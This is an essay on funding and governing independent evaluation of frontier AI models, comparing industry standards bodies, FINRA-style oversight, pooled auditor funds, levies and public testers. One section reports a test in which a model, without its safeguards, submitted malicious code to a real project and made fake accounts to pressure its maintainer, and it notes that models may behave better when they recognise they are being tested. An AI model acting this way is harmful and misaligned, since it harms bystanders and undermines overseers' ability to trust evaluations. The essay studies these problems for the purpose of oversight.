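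Tests of AI agents also use a lot of computing power, because an agent may work on one task for hours. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and the tester runs each one 20 times to see how often the model succeeds. At $25 a run, the test would cost $100,000. Running it on two versions each of ten models would cost $2 million a year, and a body with 20 such tests would spend $40 million a year.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than money, since most people who know how to test frontier models work for companies.

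Finally, somebody has to act on the results. If testing shows that a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the rules should already specify who can delay its release, how quickly they must decide and how the developer can appeal. Without such rules, a developer can release the model on schedule despite a bad result.

### Who tests now and who pays

| Tester | Who pays | How it gets access |
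|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| METR (non-profit) | Donors. METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, but has accepted free model access and computing credits. | The developer's consent |
| Commercial evaluators, such as the security company Irregular | Clients, including developers | A contract with the developer |

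CAISI is part of NIST, whose AI consortium works on measurement methods and does not evaluate commercial products.

Public money has not given CAISI much stability. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Excluding people with such ties protects CAISI from one kind of conflict of interest, but it also rules out many of the people who know most about frontier models.

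The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government started with £100 million in 2023. It has been more stable, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model either. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for a British review. The European Commission is the main exception because of its powers under the EU's AI Act.

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).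 The federal AI task force that oversees the accord began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In December the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

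These will be separate audits, and each company will hire its own auditor. Credit rating agencies worked in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank selling a bond chose and paid the agency that rated it, so an agency with strict standards could lose business to a more lenient one. An AI auditor that expects to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient with its client.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It is a good question, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from a rule requiring them.

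### When a test harms an outsider

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

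If the malicious code had reached the project's users and deleted their files, they could have blamed the institute for leaving the model connected to the internet, or Anthropic for building a model that behaved this way. Making the tester pay for all the damage could bankrupt a small non-profit, but charging the developer would give it another reason to refuse testers access.

A shared testing body could compensate the victims first, from insurance that all the developers help pay for, and settle who was at fault afterwards. Its contracts would make the tester responsible for containing the model and the developer responsible for disclosing any dangerous behaviour it already knew about. The insurer could recover the money from either party if it broke the contract.

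Better containment would prevent some of these accidents. The tester could copy a software project onto a closed network and let the model attack the copy. But a model that recognises a copy may behave better than it would in the real world. In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less and also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

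### From a federal body to a private one

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed shared testing under a US standards body with federal oversight. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model, whether it was open or closed and whichever country it came from. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

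At first, developers would share their frontier models voluntarily. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

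Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months. Developers would help design the tests at first, so they would know a good deal about them until the body began writing secret tests of its own.

The proposal asks developers to share models "up to 30 days before release". "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer that shared its model two days before release would comply. A minimum of 30 days would be much more useful, and a big improvement on the few days that outside evaluators often get.

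Industry would provide most of the money for the U.S.-led global AI watchdog that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for, because the watchdog would have to pay for large amounts of computing power and compete with developers for staff. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The government seemed interested. Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that it was already discussing voluntary release standards with developers. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

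The companies then went ahead by themselves. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks had begun before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, The Information reported in *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start the body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

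Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would reportedly write standards for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide how outside auditors become certified. Its enforcement powers have not been published and may not have been decided.

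The reported functions do not include testing models, which was the centre of Hassabis's proposal. They also fit awkwardly with the White House accord, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could found the body that certifies auditors, then hire auditors it has certified to check their own models.

### The case for and against the Standards Authority

Supporters argue that an industry body could start quickly and would cost taxpayers little. It could also pay testers more than a government agency could, which matters when developers are competing to hire them. The idea won support from people who rarely agree about AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Kahn reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has usually opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

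Most of this support was for the July proposal, which included federal oversight, and it doesn't necessarily extend to a private body.

Some critics thought even the July version was too weak. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

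Other AI companies object to the founders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but disputes who gets to write them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

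Gomez's complaint is plausible, although Cohere and Meta compete with the founders and so have their own reasons to object. If a standard required $20 million of tests for every new model, a company with $200 million in sales would spend a tenth of its revenue on testing each one, compared with 0.05% for a company with $40 billion in sales. Most of the tests might be necessary, but the founders would have little reason to look for cheaper ones.

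Foreign governments may also hesitate to rely on a body that American companies pay for. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public would probably not trust a body that measured only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies and ignored risks to jobs and privacy.

### How FINRA works

The Standards Authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It also licenses brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees.

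US law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, so a firm cannot resign to avoid an inspection. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for public comment and then approves or rejects them. Some changes, including many changes to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

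Critics still accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than spend what it takes to follow the rules.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but labeled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved the label. FINRA's decision to label none is hard to defend, although SLCG may prefer a stricter regulator because it advises law firms that litigate over securities.

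Outside governors don't guarantee independence either, because over time a board can fill its public seats with people who have close ties to the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this "composition drift".

### What the Standards Authority would lose without a supervisor

FINRA shows these weaknesses even though a government agency supervises it. The planned Standards Authority would have no such agency above it.

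If the Authority worked like FINRA, it would have to publish the proposed rule requiring $20 million of tests and explain why cheaper tests would not be enough. Cohere could object, and the supervisor could reject the rule. Without a supervisor, the founders could adopt the rule at a private meeting, and Cohere's main remedy would be an antitrust lawsuit.

A supervisor also protects the public from lax rules. If members tried to weaken a test for biological weapons risk because their newest models kept failing it, the supervisor could refuse to approve the change. The founders of a private body could make the same change without approval and might never announce it.

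Membership would be voluntary as well. A developer that failed a test could leave and release its model, and a company such as Meta might never join. The Authority could publicly criticise a member or expel it, but expulsion would free a reckless developer from the rules.

The SEC may not be the right supervisor for AI, since its staff know far more about securities than about neural networks. The job could go instead to an agency with technical expertise, much as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces reliability standards that a private non-profit writes for the US electricity grid. CAISI would be a better technical fit than the SEC, but Congress would have to give it legal powers and far more staff.

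### A pooled fund that assigns the evaluators

Developers could also pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators for them. The fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each new model by lottery, and pay a fixed fee. An evaluator could not win more work by pleasing the developer, because the developer would have no say in who got the next job.

The best evidence for this approach comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the state's environmental regulator at 473 plants. At about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements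 to check them, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. It is still much stronger evidence than opinion, which makes up most of the debate about AI auditors.

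The method may work less well for AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two competent evaluators may disagree about how dangerous a model is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models. A lottery also needs enough evaluators to choose from, and only a few organisations can do this work well.

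In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain complex bonds. The final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never set up the board. An AI fund that assigned auditors would probably meet similar opposition from companies that prefer to choose their own.

### Government examiners with accredited verifiers

Anthropic's Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This would solve the problems of both access and enforcement, because a developer would have to submit its model before selling it, and the agency could act on a bad result.

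An agency might not have enough staff to examine every model in depth. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed combining government examination with accredited verifiers. Accreditation means an official body checks whether the verifiers are competent and independent, and it can withdraw approval if they do poor work.

Accreditation does not remove the conflict of interest if developers can choose any accredited verifier, since they can still look for the most lenient one. The agency could repeat a random sample of the tests, as the inspectors in Gujarat did, and stop accrediting verifiers whose results were consistently too favourable. It could also assign the verifiers itself.

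The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when examiners depend on the company they examine. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and it did not fully understand how a flight-control system had changed during development. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after that system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Verifiers who don't work for any AI developer would reduce this risk, but the agency overseeing them would still need enough experts of its own to notice when a verifier was wrong.

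### Direct public funding

A government can also pay for all the testing itself, as Britain does. The tester's budget then doesn't depend on the companies whose models it tests. Those companies can still refuse to share their models, so public funding works much better when the tester has a legal right of access.

Public testers depend on politicians for support. That support can shrink quickly, as it did when the Environmental Protection Agency cut its grant to the Health Effects Institute. CAISI lost its director while federal agencies were fighting over AI policy. A government that wants its country's developers to stay ahead may also prefer not to hear that their best model is unsafe.

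The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a compromise that separates safety standards, testing infrastructure and evaluation. Only non-industry money would fund the standards that define what counts as safe. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software that any evaluator could use. Evaluation would have its own structure and funding. Developers could then pay for the most expensive equipment without gaining influence over the standards.

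### A levy on three developers

Suppose a testing body employs 200 people at an average cost of $400,000 each, or $80 million a year. It spends another $40 million on computing and $40 million on security, insurance and everything else, for a total budget of $160 million.

Three developers fund the shared evaluations through a levy. Each pays 0.5 percent of its AI revenue, with a minimum of $10 million and a maximum of $100 million.

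| Developer | AI revenue | 0.5% of revenue | Payment after floor and cap | Share of the budget | Payment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $40 billion | $200 million | $100 million | 62.5% | 0.25% |
| Medium | $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 31.25% | 0.5% |
| Small | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | 6.25% | 1% |
| Total | $51 billion | $255 million | $160 million | 100% | |

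The cap makes the body less dependent on its largest payer. With the floor but no cap, the large developer would provide 77 percent of the money. A cap of $50 million would lower its share to 45 percent, but the budget would fall to $110 million.

The floor is barely worth having, because it raises only $5 million more than the ordinary rate would and makes the small developer pay four times the share of revenue that the large one pays. A start-up with a powerful model and $100 million in revenue would pay 10 percent of that revenue. Dropping the floor would cut the body's budget by about 3 percent and address part of Gomez's complaint.

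If the large developer leaves, the body has $60 million a year and is $100 million short. To make up the difference, the other two would have to pay 2.7 times as much, or $133 million for the medium developer and $27 million for the small one, so both would have a good reason to leave too. The body would save some money by testing fewer models, but it would still need most of its staff and security, and the models it no longer tested might be the most dangerous ones.

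The large developer might never need to leave to put pressure on the body. If it said it was "reviewing its membership" shortly before a critical report came out, the staff would understand that it might leave over the report.

A reserve would weaken that threat. If each developer paid double in the first year, the body would start with an extra $160 million. That would cover the $100 million annual gap for about 19 months, provided the contract barred the departing company from taking back its share. In that time, the body could find other funders or ask the government for help.

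A law requiring every company that sells a frontier model in the country to pay a levy would close the gap for the long term. Brokerages are already required to belong to FINRA in the same way. The law or a public agency should set the rate, because companies that negotiate their own fees can ask for easier tests in return. The reserve would still be useful if the large developer's revenue collapsed or a legislature cut the levy.

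### Which design resists capture best

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Easiest way to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Standards Authority, as reported | Probably the developer, from a certified list | Write easy standards, or leave |
| FINRA-style body with a supervisor | The body | Fill the public seats with friends of the industry |
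| Government examiner with accredited verifiers | The agency, or the developer from an approved list | Starve the agency of staff |
| Direct public funding | The public tester | Withhold models or cut the budget |
| Pooled fund with a compulsory levy | The fund, by lottery | Lobby for a lower levy or easier thresholds |

The pooled fund with a compulsory levy would be the hardest for a developer to capture, as long as a public agency also has the power to demand models and delay their release. The developer could not choose its evaluator, stop paying after a bad result or decide what counted as a pass. The agency would use public money to set the thresholds, so rival developers would avoid the antitrust risk of agreeing on them.

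It would also be one of the slowest designs to create, because Congress would have to pass a law, and in late 2026 the White House still preferred voluntary pledges. In the example, developers would pay $160 million a year, and taxpayers would pay for the agency on top of that. A compulsory 30-day review would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and a month is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

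Politicians who wanted lenient thresholds for their country's companies could still capture the agency. Publishing the thresholds and a summary of every result would at least let outsiders see when a government had ignored a warning.

The companies could adopt part of this design without waiting for a law. The six that signed the White House accord have each promised to hire an auditor. They could put the money they would have paid those auditors into a common fund, let an independent body such as a national academy assign the auditors, and set a date for the first reports. This would cost them little more than hiring auditors separately. Any company could still withdraw, but it would have to do so publicly.
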